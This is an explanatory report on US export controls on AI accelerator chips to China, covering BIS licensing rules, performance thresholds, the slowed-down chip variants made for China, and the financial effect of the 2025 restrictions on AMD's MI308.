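# US export controls on AI chips and the market for suppliers other than Nvidia

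## AI accelerators, the companies that make them and how US export control works

Since 2022 the United States has required a government licence for the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, gave a military reason when it revised the rules a year later. It argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them in order to overtake the American military (BIS, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also describes an industrial aim of keeping the American lead in chips and slowing the growth of Chinese competitors.

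Since then, the US has tightened and loosened its limits on what companies may sell many times. Most commentary on these changes concerns Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most of the world's AI chips, but the rules apply equally to its American rivals, of which AMD is the best known. These rivals also lose Chinese customers to the restrictions, but they might gain customers elsewhere if buyers who have watched Nvidia suddenly lose a market decide they want a second supplier. Whether that happens depends heavily on how easily buyers can switch chips and on how far US law reaches.

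### What an accelerator does and why buyers are slow to switch

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia and AMD developed theirs from graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the industry still call both kinds of chip GPUs. A neural network consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies large grids of these weights by the incoming data. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them at the same time. An accelerator can do many thousands at once, far more than a general-purpose processor.

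Training, the process that sets the weights, takes so much of this arithmetic that no single chip could finish it in a useful time. In January 2025 BIS proposed to control models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's note *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put that at roughly double the operations used to train the most advanced models of the time. A high-end accelerator at the time could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 30,000 chips would need about three months if the network between them kept up.

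Inference, which means running a trained model, takes far less arithmetic per answer than training, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people at once. The speed of inference is often limited by memory, because the chip has to read through the model's weights to generate each small piece of text. If a model occupies 100 gigabytes and the chip's memory supplies 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can make at most 40 passes a second, however fast its arithmetic is. One pass can serve many users together, which makes the business affordable. To supply the weights faster, accelerator makers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with very wide connections, right beside the processor.

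Software is the first obstacle for a buyer who wants to replace Nvidia's chips. Programmers use Nvidia's hardware through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines that the company has built up since 2007 and supports only on its own chips. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is newer and open-source. Much AI code is now written in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which work with both, so a standard model will often run on AMD hardware with few changes. Making it run fast takes more work, because AI laboratories write their own low-level routines for the most time-consuming steps and tune them to one chip's memory and networking. Their engineers have to repeat that work for a new chip. A company that runs a few models at enormous scale can spread the cost over many chips, but a smaller firm with many different programs usually cannot.

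Supply is another constraint. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nearly all of these chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which outside China comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. AMD therefore cannot double its output when a large Nvidia customer switches to it, unless it reserved the factory capacity and memory long before. It also cannot easily move a design to another manufacturer, because engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturer's process and would have to rework it for another's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats factory capacity as a shared resource. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants to sell certain chips to China to certify, among other things, that making them will not take factory capacity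 away from American customers.

### Who makes accelerators

Nobody can give exact market shares, because most of Google's and Amazon's chips go into their own data centres and have no sale price. NVIDIA (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026, more than twice the figure of a year earlier and over nine tenths of the company's total revenue. This includes networking equipment as well as accelerators, so it shows the size of Nvidia's business but not its market share.

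Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras sell to any customer the law allows. AMD's accelerators are called Instinct and have model numbers that begin with MI; Intel's are called Gaudi. Cerebras, a much smaller Californian company, makes a single giant processor from a whole silicon wafer and keeps its working data in memory on the wafer, so it does not use HBM. Export controls affect these four companies directly by prohibiting them from filling some orders.

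Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Both companies install their chips mainly in their own data centres and rent out the computing power, so a ban on shipping chips to China costs them little directly. They have more at stake in rules about who may rent computing power and which countries may host large data centres.

The main Chinese makers are Huawei (whose accelerators are called Ascend), Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. US law makes it harder for them to manufacture chips by restricting their access to foreign factories, equipment and memory, but it also protects them from competition by keeping the strongest foreign chips out of China. According to the Congressional Research Service, AMD adapted its x86 processor architecture in 2016 for a joint venture with Chinese firms that the US government later blacklisted, and Hygon's processors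 came out of that venture.

### From the control list to the licence

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it can amend at its discretion. An exporter has to work through these rules in a set order. Suppose AMD wants to ship its MI325X accelerator to a data-centre operator in Shanghai.

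The exporter must first classify the product using the Commerce Control List in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sorts sensitive goods under codes. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added codes 3A090 for advanced accelerator chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A year later, BIS added sub-entries marked ".z" to nine other codes, so that products listed there for other reasons come under the same control if they are equally powerful. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its performance, and the MI325X is well above the threshold.

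Goods on the list can still be sold, but exporters need a licence for certain destinations and recipients. A licence is the government's permission for one exporter to send specified goods to specified recipients, and it can be narrow. NVIDIA (2026) said the licences it received in August 2025 covered certain H20 chips, a model slowed down for the Chinese market, for certain customers based in China. The rules also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying for a licence if it meets set conditions.

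The licence requirement for accelerators covered China from the start. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to more countries, including all those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Under the same revision, an exporter also needs a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The rule covers the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company, for example. Some exporters later doubted whether it still applied to the most powerful chips, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

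Officials then judge AMD's application by a standard called a review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, though BIS clarified in 2023 that approvals are still possible. Under a policy of denial, they cannot approve the application.

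Until January 2026, applications to export the MI325X to China faced a presumption of denial. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved chips of that class, including the MI325X, to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. The review policy can therefore matter to a chipmaker as much as the control list, because it determines whether preparing for a Chinese order is worthwhile.

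AMD must also check whether its customer is on the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to send them goods on the control list and some other goods. Huawei and Hygon are both listed. Because the restrictions apply to named entities, a company can restructure to avoid them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)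 prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Letters and sudden rules

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, without publishing a rule. Under section 744.21 of the EAR, it may tell an exporter that particular goods now need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military user in China or a few other countries. BIS rarely used these "is informed" letters, according to *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

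The controls on accelerators began with direct notices to companies. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips needed a licence for China and Russia, "effective immediately", according to the company's securities filing, reproduced in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that AMD's chips were restricted at the same time. The general rule followed six weeks later. According to NVIDIA (2025), the government again notified the company directly on 9 April 2025, this time that the H20 needed a licence for China.

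BIS can withdraw such a requirement as quickly as it imposes it. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for Chinese sales, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnet exports to American firms. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so two rivals with comparable chips can temporarily face different rules.

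General rules can arrive with little more warning. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft and hear objections first, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once or within weeks while the agency collects comments. When companies complained about this after October 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a fair point about enforcement, but without a delay a chipmaker may learn of a new restriction when the goods are already in the warehouse. BIS does not always write the rules itself. According to a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule of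 November 2026.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

TSMC makes AI accelerators in Taiwan, and they can be shipped to Shanghai without passing through the United States. The United States claims authority over such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because of the US technology used to make them.

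The advanced computing rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* has a product test and a destination test. To meet the product test, an item must be an advanced computing item on the control list. It must also be either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or the output of a plant that is itself such a product. A plant qualifies if even one "major component" is such a product, and BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Leading chip factories everywhere use some American tools, so practically every advanced accelerator made outside China meets the product test.

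The destination test has broadened. In 2022 it covered China, and in 2023 BIS added other countries and Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license chip exports worldwide, extended the test to all destinations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made accelerator can therefore be subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but its seller needs a licence only for certain destinations, buyers or uses.

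A separate version of the rule covers chips made for particular companies on the Entity List. BIS created it in 2020 to target Huawei, and any manufacturer that uses American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei now falls under US control. In December 2024 BIS applied the same kind of jurisdiction to memory, so its China-wide controls on HBM also cover South Korean producers.

One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the first controls were too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that put only American firms at a disadvantage. For accelerators, the foreign direct product rule removes much of the risk that suppliers in third countries will take over these sales, because a Korean or European designer that has its chips made at TSMC needs the same licence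 for China as AMD does. Chips made in Chinese factories are the exception, though BIS asserts some authority over them too. In May 2025 it concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that anyone using them would also be in violation.

For years these rules governed the movement of chips and left a Chinese company largely free to rent them in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to large-scale renting of this kind. The main events, in order, are these:

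| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | The US government imposes licence requirements on Nvidia and AMD by letter |
| October 2022 | BIS publishes the first general controls on advanced chips for China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the controls and extends them to more countries |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The US government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
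| August 2025 | BIS approves Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 for sale in China |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200, the MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

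## How performance thresholds decide which chips can be sold

An exporter finds out whether an accelerator needs a licence by comparing a few numbers from its data sheet with limits on the Commerce Control List. BIS has changed both the limits and the choice of numbers since 2022, and chipmakers have responded to most changes with a version for China, slowed down to stay just under the limits. The choice of numbers matters because two chips can be about equally useful to a customer and still fall on opposite sides of a limit.

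### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the present formula in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and is conventionally counted as two operations on data sheets. An exporter can therefore skip the factor of 2 and calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Most accelerators run about twice as fast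 when the numbers are half as long, so TPP is usually about the same at each bit length. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Many data sheets lead with a speed "with sparsity". If half of a network's weights are zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip those multiplications, and the manufacturer advertises double the ordinary speed. The formula uses the ordinary, or dense, speed, so anyone working from an Nvidia data sheet usually has to halve the advertised figure first.

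A further measure relates speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area counts only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the raised kind found in advanced chips, so a maker cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. But the formula uses the area of the whole die, so circuits the maker has switched off still count towards it.

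### From interconnect speed to density

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on the speed measure (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the interconnect limit also covered chips that could be programmed to reach that rate, so a software restriction alone would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect of exactly 600 GB/s.

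If a chip must meet two conditions to be restricted, it can be sold when it fails to meet either one. Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic performance, cut its interconnect to 400 GB/s and sold the result as the A800. Within weeks of the rule, the Chinese server makers Inspur and H3C were producing machines with the A800, according to a Reuters report summarised in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. An analyst told Reuters that the cut was a significant downgrade for data centres that link thousands of chips. A customer running a model on a handful of chips would have been affected much less. Nvidia later modified its faster H100 the same way and called it the H800.

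Intel followed in July 2023 with a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 that had 21 Ethernet ports instead of 24. Each port carries 100 gigabits a second in each direction, or 25 GB/s in total, so 24 ports reach the limit of 600 GB/s. The 21 ports carry 525 GB/s, and the connection to the host computer adds about 64, for a total of about 589 GB/s.

Three months later BIS closed this loophole. The October 2023 rule removed the interconnect bandwidth test and replaced it with a density threshold, the National Law Review reported. Officials said the new threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, but both chips exceed the TPP limit of 4,800 regardless of density. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800. They had been exempt only because of the interconnect condition.

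The density test does its work on smaller chips. BIS wanted to stop buyers from assembling many modest data-centre chips into a system as powerful as a restricted one. Nvidia's L4, a small inference card, has a TPP of only about 1,940, but its die measures about 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.6. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits are these:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs for China |
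|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Prior notice to BIS under a licence exception |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Prior notice to BIS under a licence exception |

Where rows overlap, the stricter one applies. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described the notification tier as covering chips just below the restricted threshold. Until the 2025 letters, a chip below the thresholds in all four rows could be exported freely to China if the buyer and the use were lawful.

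Together the limits set a maximum speed, measured in TPP, that depends on the size of the chip. To avoid both the licence and the notice, a data-centre chip with less than 500 square millimetres of countable silicon must stay below a TPP of 1,600. Above 500 square millimetres, the maximum rises by 3.2 per square millimetre until it reaches 2,400 at 750. It stays at 2,400 up to 1,500 square millimetres, then rises by 1.6 per square millimetre until it reaches 4,800 at 3,000, where it remains for larger chips.

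Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, almost exactly to that maximum. The H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, for which the maximum TPP is 2,400. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Nvidia removed about 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the 2023 rule set no limit on memory or interconnect bandwidth. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, about a fifth faster than the H100's 3,350. Reading the weights is often the slowest step in inference, so Chinese buyers could get a chip that matched or beat the banned H100 in some uses.

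AMD took longer to get a product below the threshold. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the company had asked the Commerce Department to clear a slowed-down accelerator for China, and that officials found it still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD then sold the MI308, a less powerful version of its MI300 chips. AMD's public data sheets don't cover the MI308, but to need no licence under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip like this had to have a TPP below 4,800, less than a quarter of the MI325X's.

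### The letters of April 2025

In April 2025 the government began restricting chips by memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had left out. Nvidia said in a securities filing that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched it on either measure or a combination of the two. AMD disclosed that its MI308 now needed a licence as well. Both chips still met the published performance limits, but the companies were left with stock they could not ship.

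The government did not publish the limits, but the Financial Times reported figures from a notice Intel had sent to its Chinese customers. The notice said a chip needed a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB/s, its input and output bandwidth reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two together reached 1,700 GB/s. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit. Intel had prepared versions of its newer Gaudi 3 for China with less computing power but the full 3,700 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so they needed a licence too.

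AI accelerators of the usual design can't easily stay under a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s. One stack of H100-generation high-bandwidth memory supplies roughly 800 GB/s, and accelerators normally carry five or more stacks. Nvidia responded to the limit with the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses the cheaper memory found on graphics cards. Reuters reported its bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s.

The history of the main data-centre designs up to that point shows how long each one lasted:

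| Chip | Maker and date | What the maker reduced | What stopped free sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Nvidia, November 2022 | Interconnect | Speed test, October 2023 |
| H800 | Nvidia, 2023 | Interconnect | Speed test, October 2023 |
| Gaudi 2, Chinese version | Intel, July 2023 | Interconnect | Speed test, October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia, early 2024 | Arithmetic | Letter, April 2025 |
| MI308 | AMD, 2024 | Arithmetic | Letter, April 2025 |
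| Gaudi 3, Chinese versions | Intel, 2024 | Arithmetic | Bandwidth limits, April 2025 |

### The line of January 2026

The limits introduced in January 2026 decide only which licence applications get case-by-case review. Whether a chip needs a licence still depends on the 2023 thresholds and any letters from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau offers this milder review for exports from the United States to China or Macau if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it. The total includes bandwidth to all DRAM, on or off the chip's package, except memory that the chip reaches through its interconnect.

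The H200 shows how to do the sum. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, which means 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplied by 8, that gives a TPP of 15,832. AMD's data sheet for the MI325X lists 2,614.9 trillion dense operations at 8 bits, which gives 20,919. The same calculation for other chips produces this comparison:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
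|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| AMD MI308 | Under 4,800 | At most about 5,300, as in the MI300X | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 29,360 | 3,700 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H100 meets the January 2026 thresholds, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, which also meets them, and slower memory. Some legal commentary, such as the Compute Law Blog, wrongly lists the H100 as a chip that exceeds the thresholds and still faces a presumption of denial. Multiplying the H100's headline speed with sparsity by 8 would give 31,664, which is over the limit, but the same calculation would put the H200 over too, and the rule names the H200 as a chip that qualifies.

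Two other government documents support the dense figures. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie equated that with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each, which is almost exactly the H100's figure. In the week of the new review policy, President Trump also imposed a tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) defines the chips it covers by two narrow brackets. The H200 fits the first, which is 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and the MI325X fits the second, which is 20,800 to 21,100 TPP with 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s.

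The January rule also gives vendors little reason to design another chip for China alone. The rules of the previous three years encouraged vendors to make slowed-down versions, but this one favours standard products that are a generation old. To get case-by-case review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the permitted volume depends on how much of the same product the vendor has shipped to American customers. A China-only chip has no such shipments, so its allowance would be zero. Applicants must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

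### Whether new thresholds hurt smaller vendors more

A common argument is that every new threshold favours the market leader, because adapting a chip costs about the same however many units the vendor sells, so the cost per chip is higher for a small vendor. If the work cost $50 million, it would add $100 per chip for a company selling 500,000 chips and $2,500 per chip for one selling 20,000. How much this matters depends on the real cost, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel do not report what they have spent on adapting chips for China.

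Judging by the designs, adapting an existing chip to meet the thresholds probably costs much less than developing a new one. Nvidia made the A800 and H20 by restricting parts of existing dies, and Intel removed three ports from the Gaudi 2. The vendor does not have to design new silicon, though it still has to test the new version, adjust its software and persuade customers to qualify it. The slowed-down chip also takes up the same factory capacity as the full one and sells for less. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described the H20 and a planned successor, the B20, as having lower margins and selling prices. This lost revenue grows with the number of chips sold, so it does not affect small vendors disproportionately.

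The cost of understanding the rules is roughly fixed, so it is a heavier burden for a start-up than for AMD or Intel, which have their own export lawyers. One commenter on the 2022 controls told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow them, and that many small and medium-sized firms would either break them unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed about the complexity but simplified the calculation for accelerators.

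Timing supports the argument better than cost does. A new version earns money only between its launch and the next rule. Nvidia began selling the A800 within about a month of the first controls and sold it for roughly a year. Intel released the Chinese Gaudi 2 nine months after the same controls, and the next rule took effect four months later. That chip has a TPP of about 6,900, well above the 4,800 threshold, so Intel could not make it exportable by changing the interconnect again. AMD was still seeking clearance for a chip in March 2024, when Nvidia's H20 was already reaching customers, and the letter of April 2025 ended license-free sales of both companies' products at the same time. The sample is only three vendors and a handful of chips, and Intel's slowness may have had other causes. But the pattern fits a disadvantage for companies that have fewer engineers to spare and cannot keep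 a second design ready.

On the other hand, a threshold can suit a particular rival's chip, as the January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP suits AMD's MI325X. BIS describes the policy as covering "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", yet the MI325X has 32% more TPP than the H200 and 25% more memory bandwidth. A limit just above the H200, such as 16,000, would have excluded the MI325X, which is only 0.4% below the actual limit. Because the formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, AMD would have lost access to case-by-case review by advertising 2,625 trillion operations a second instead of 2,614.9. BIS names the MI325X in the rule, so officials evidently meant to include it, but they do not explain how they chose 21,000.

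The density test may also have favoured AMD, though there is less sign that this was intended. Nvidia built the H20 on a single die, which limited it to a TPP of 2,400 without a licence or notice. AMD builds the MI300 family from several compute dies stacked on other logic dies. All are made in non-planar processes, so the area used in the test includes much more silicon. A chip with 2,500 square millimetres of such silicon could have reached a TPP of almost 4,000 without a licence or notice. AMD's advantage was clearer in gaming cards, which the 2023 rule exempts below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia had to make a slower version of its RTX 4090 for China because the card had a TPP of about 5,300, while AMD's best card of the time had a TPP of about 2,000 and needed no change.

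Other designs do badly under the same formulas. Intel's Gaudi 3 is slightly slower than the H200 at 8 bits, with 1,835 trillion operations a second. Unlike most accelerators, it is just as fast at 16 bits, and because the highest result counts, its TPP is 29,360. That is far above the January 2026 limit, although its memory is slower than the H200's. Cerebras has a harder problem, because BIS measures each chip separately and each Cerebras chip is a whole wafer. The company advertises 125,000 trillion operations a second for its WSE-3. Even if the dense speed were a tenth of that, the TPP at 16 bits would be 200,000, more than nine times the limit. Nvidia can sell many H200s whose combined TPP exceeds this figure, but Cerebras cannot divide its wafer into smaller chips without giving up the design that sets it apart.

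TPP limits can also disadvantage a vendor whose chips are slower in use than their theoretical performance suggests. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre if the seller knows the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H200s or 574 AMD MI325Xs. If a customer's software gets a smaller share of the theoretical peak out of AMD's chips than Nvidia's, a data centre with AMD chips can do less work for its Chinese customers before reaching the threshold.

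## What a sudden restriction does to a chipmaker's accounts

When the letters of April 2025 ended unrestricted sales of the MI308 and the H20, AMD and Nvidia already had the chips in warehouses and on production lines, with more on order. Both companies recorded large losses on that stock within weeks. AMD reported the effect of the MI308 separately for most of 2025, so outsiders can trace it from the first warning to the partial recovery.

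### From an order to a charge

AMD commits money to accelerators long before it can sell them. It sometimes pays suppliers in advance, and manufacturing and packaging take months. At the end of March 2026, AMD (2026) reported $8.0 billion of inventory, about five months' worth at the rate the company was then selling goods. In its filing for the same quarter, AMD also reported $25.7 billion of unconditional commitments, mainly for wafers, substrates and components, multi-year agreements with cloud providers, and licences for software and technology. Of these commitments, $18.3 billion fell due before the end of the year.

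A licence requirement that takes effect overnight leaves these orders in place. The chipmaker can hold the finished chips and hope for a licence, or look for a buyer elsewhere. It can still legally sell a China-specific chip in most of the world, but a customer in Texas or Frankfurt can buy the full version and has little reason to buy the slower one unless it is very cheap. Unfinished stock gives the chipmaker more choice, since some of the parts may be usable in other products.

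US accounting rules do not let a company value inventory at more than it expects to get from selling it. If AMD no longer expects to sell a batch of chips, it writes down their value and adds the loss to its cost of sales in the same quarter. It also has to recognise losses it expects on orders it cannot cancel. Together, these losses make up the inventory charge, which reduces gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold.

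Adding the charge to lost sales counts the production cost twice. Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and could be sold to a Chinese buyer for $10,000. If the government blocks the sale, the company loses $10,000 of revenue and records a $6,000 charge. Instead of making $4,000 on the chip, it loses $6,000, so it is $10,000 worse off, not $16,000. If the company has not yet ordered the chip, it loses only the $4,000 profit it had hoped to make.

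If the company later gets a licence and sells the chip, it records $10,000 of revenue with almost no cost against it, because it has already recorded the cost. The gross margin for that quarter looks unusually high as a result.

### AMD's MI308 in 2025

AMD completed its first assessment of the new requirement on 15 April 2025 and warned investors of charges of up to about $800 million (AMD, 2025). It expected to apply for licences but could not be sure of getting them. Its second quarter had begun about two weeks earlier, so the whole effect fell in that quarter. AMD's forecast for the quarter included the full $800 million (AMD, 2025).

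The charge was $800 million, the top of the estimated range. AMD (2025) reported second-quarter revenue of $7,685 million, then a record. Its adjusted gross margin, which leaves out items such as stock-based pay and the gradual write-off of acquired technology, was 43%. Adjusted gross profit was $3,326 million. Without the charge, it would have been $4,126 million, or 54% of revenue, the same margin as in the quarter before.

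The charge left AMD with an operating loss of $134 million instead of a profit of $666 million. Its data-centre division, which sells server processors as well as accelerators, lost $155 million but would have earned about $645 million without the charge. The company still reported net income of $872 million, but it owed that to an $853 million tax benefit unrelated to chips.

Lost sales are harder to measure, because AMD does not publish quarterly revenue for each accelerator. The market research firm TrendForce, summarising press reports, put the loss at about $700 million for the second quarter and $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in total. The total came from Bloomberg and was roughly 20% of the AI sales AMD had been expected to make in 2025. It equals 4% to 5% of AMD's overall revenue that year, which was $34.6 billion.

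AMD's accounts record the $800 million as inventory and related costs, although SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as lost sales. The same article quotes Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, telling analysts that the restrictions had "effectively eliminated" MI308 sales to China. She said AI revenue fell from a year earlier partly for this reason and partly because AMD had begun moving to its next generation of chips.

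BIS approved the MI308 for sale in August, but AMD (2025) reported no MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter and left them out of its fourth-quarter forecast. According to TrendForce's *AMD Forecasts Strong Q4 After Record Q3 Sales*, Su told analysts in November that the company had received some licences and was still assessing demand. It was also holding partly finished chips that it could complete if the market opened.

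AMD began shipping MI308s to China in the fourth quarter of its 2025 financial year, when it sold about $390 million of them and reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge (AMD, 2026). The reversal recovered 45% of the original charge and left a net charge for the year of about $440 million, or 1.3% of revenue.

These sales raised AMD's revenue and gross margin in the fourth quarter. AMD had forecast revenue of $9.6 billion, give or take $300 million, and reported $10.27 billion. Without the MI308 it would have reported $9.88 billion, within its forecast range. The adjusted gross margin was 57%, and AMD calculated that it would have been 55% without the Chinese sales and the reversal. The headline margin rose from 43% to 57% in half a year, while the underlying margin rose by about one point.

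The same accounts give a rough idea of how profitable the MI308 is. To calculate its margin without the chip, AMD removed $430 million of gross profit. That is more than the chip's $390 million of revenue because $360 million of it came from reversing the earlier write-down. If AMD had never written the stock down, it would have made the remaining $70 million on those sales, a margin of roughly 18%. AMD does not explain why this is so far below its usual margin, but the lower price of slowed-down chips may be part of the reason.

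| Quarter | AMD's revenue ($ million) | MI308 sales to China | Inventory effect | Adjusted gross margin | Margin without MI308 effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 7,685 | Not disclosed | $800 million charge | 43% | 54% |
| Q3 2025 | 9,246 | None | None | 54% | 54% |
| Q4 2025 | 10,270 | About $390 million | $360 million reversal | 57% | 55% |
| Q1 2026 | 10,253 | About $100 million forecast, actual figure not in the results | None reported | 55% | Not disclosed |
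| Q2 2026 | 11,536 | Not in the results | None reported | 56% | Not disclosed |

### The trail fades in 2026

In February 2026 AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter. Neither its May earnings release nor management's discussion in the quarterly filing gave the actual figure. The second-quarter release, AMD (2026), mentions the MI308 only to explain the charge a year earlier.

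Some indirect evidence suggests that sales fell as forecast. Converge Digest reported that AMD's data-centre AI revenue declined modestly in the first quarter of 2026 because Chinese revenue was lower than in the fourth quarter. If the forecast was accurate, MI308 sales fell by about $290 million. Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first quarter results* also attributed the small drop in Instinct sales to China, but noted that Instinct sales were still 38% higher than a year before.

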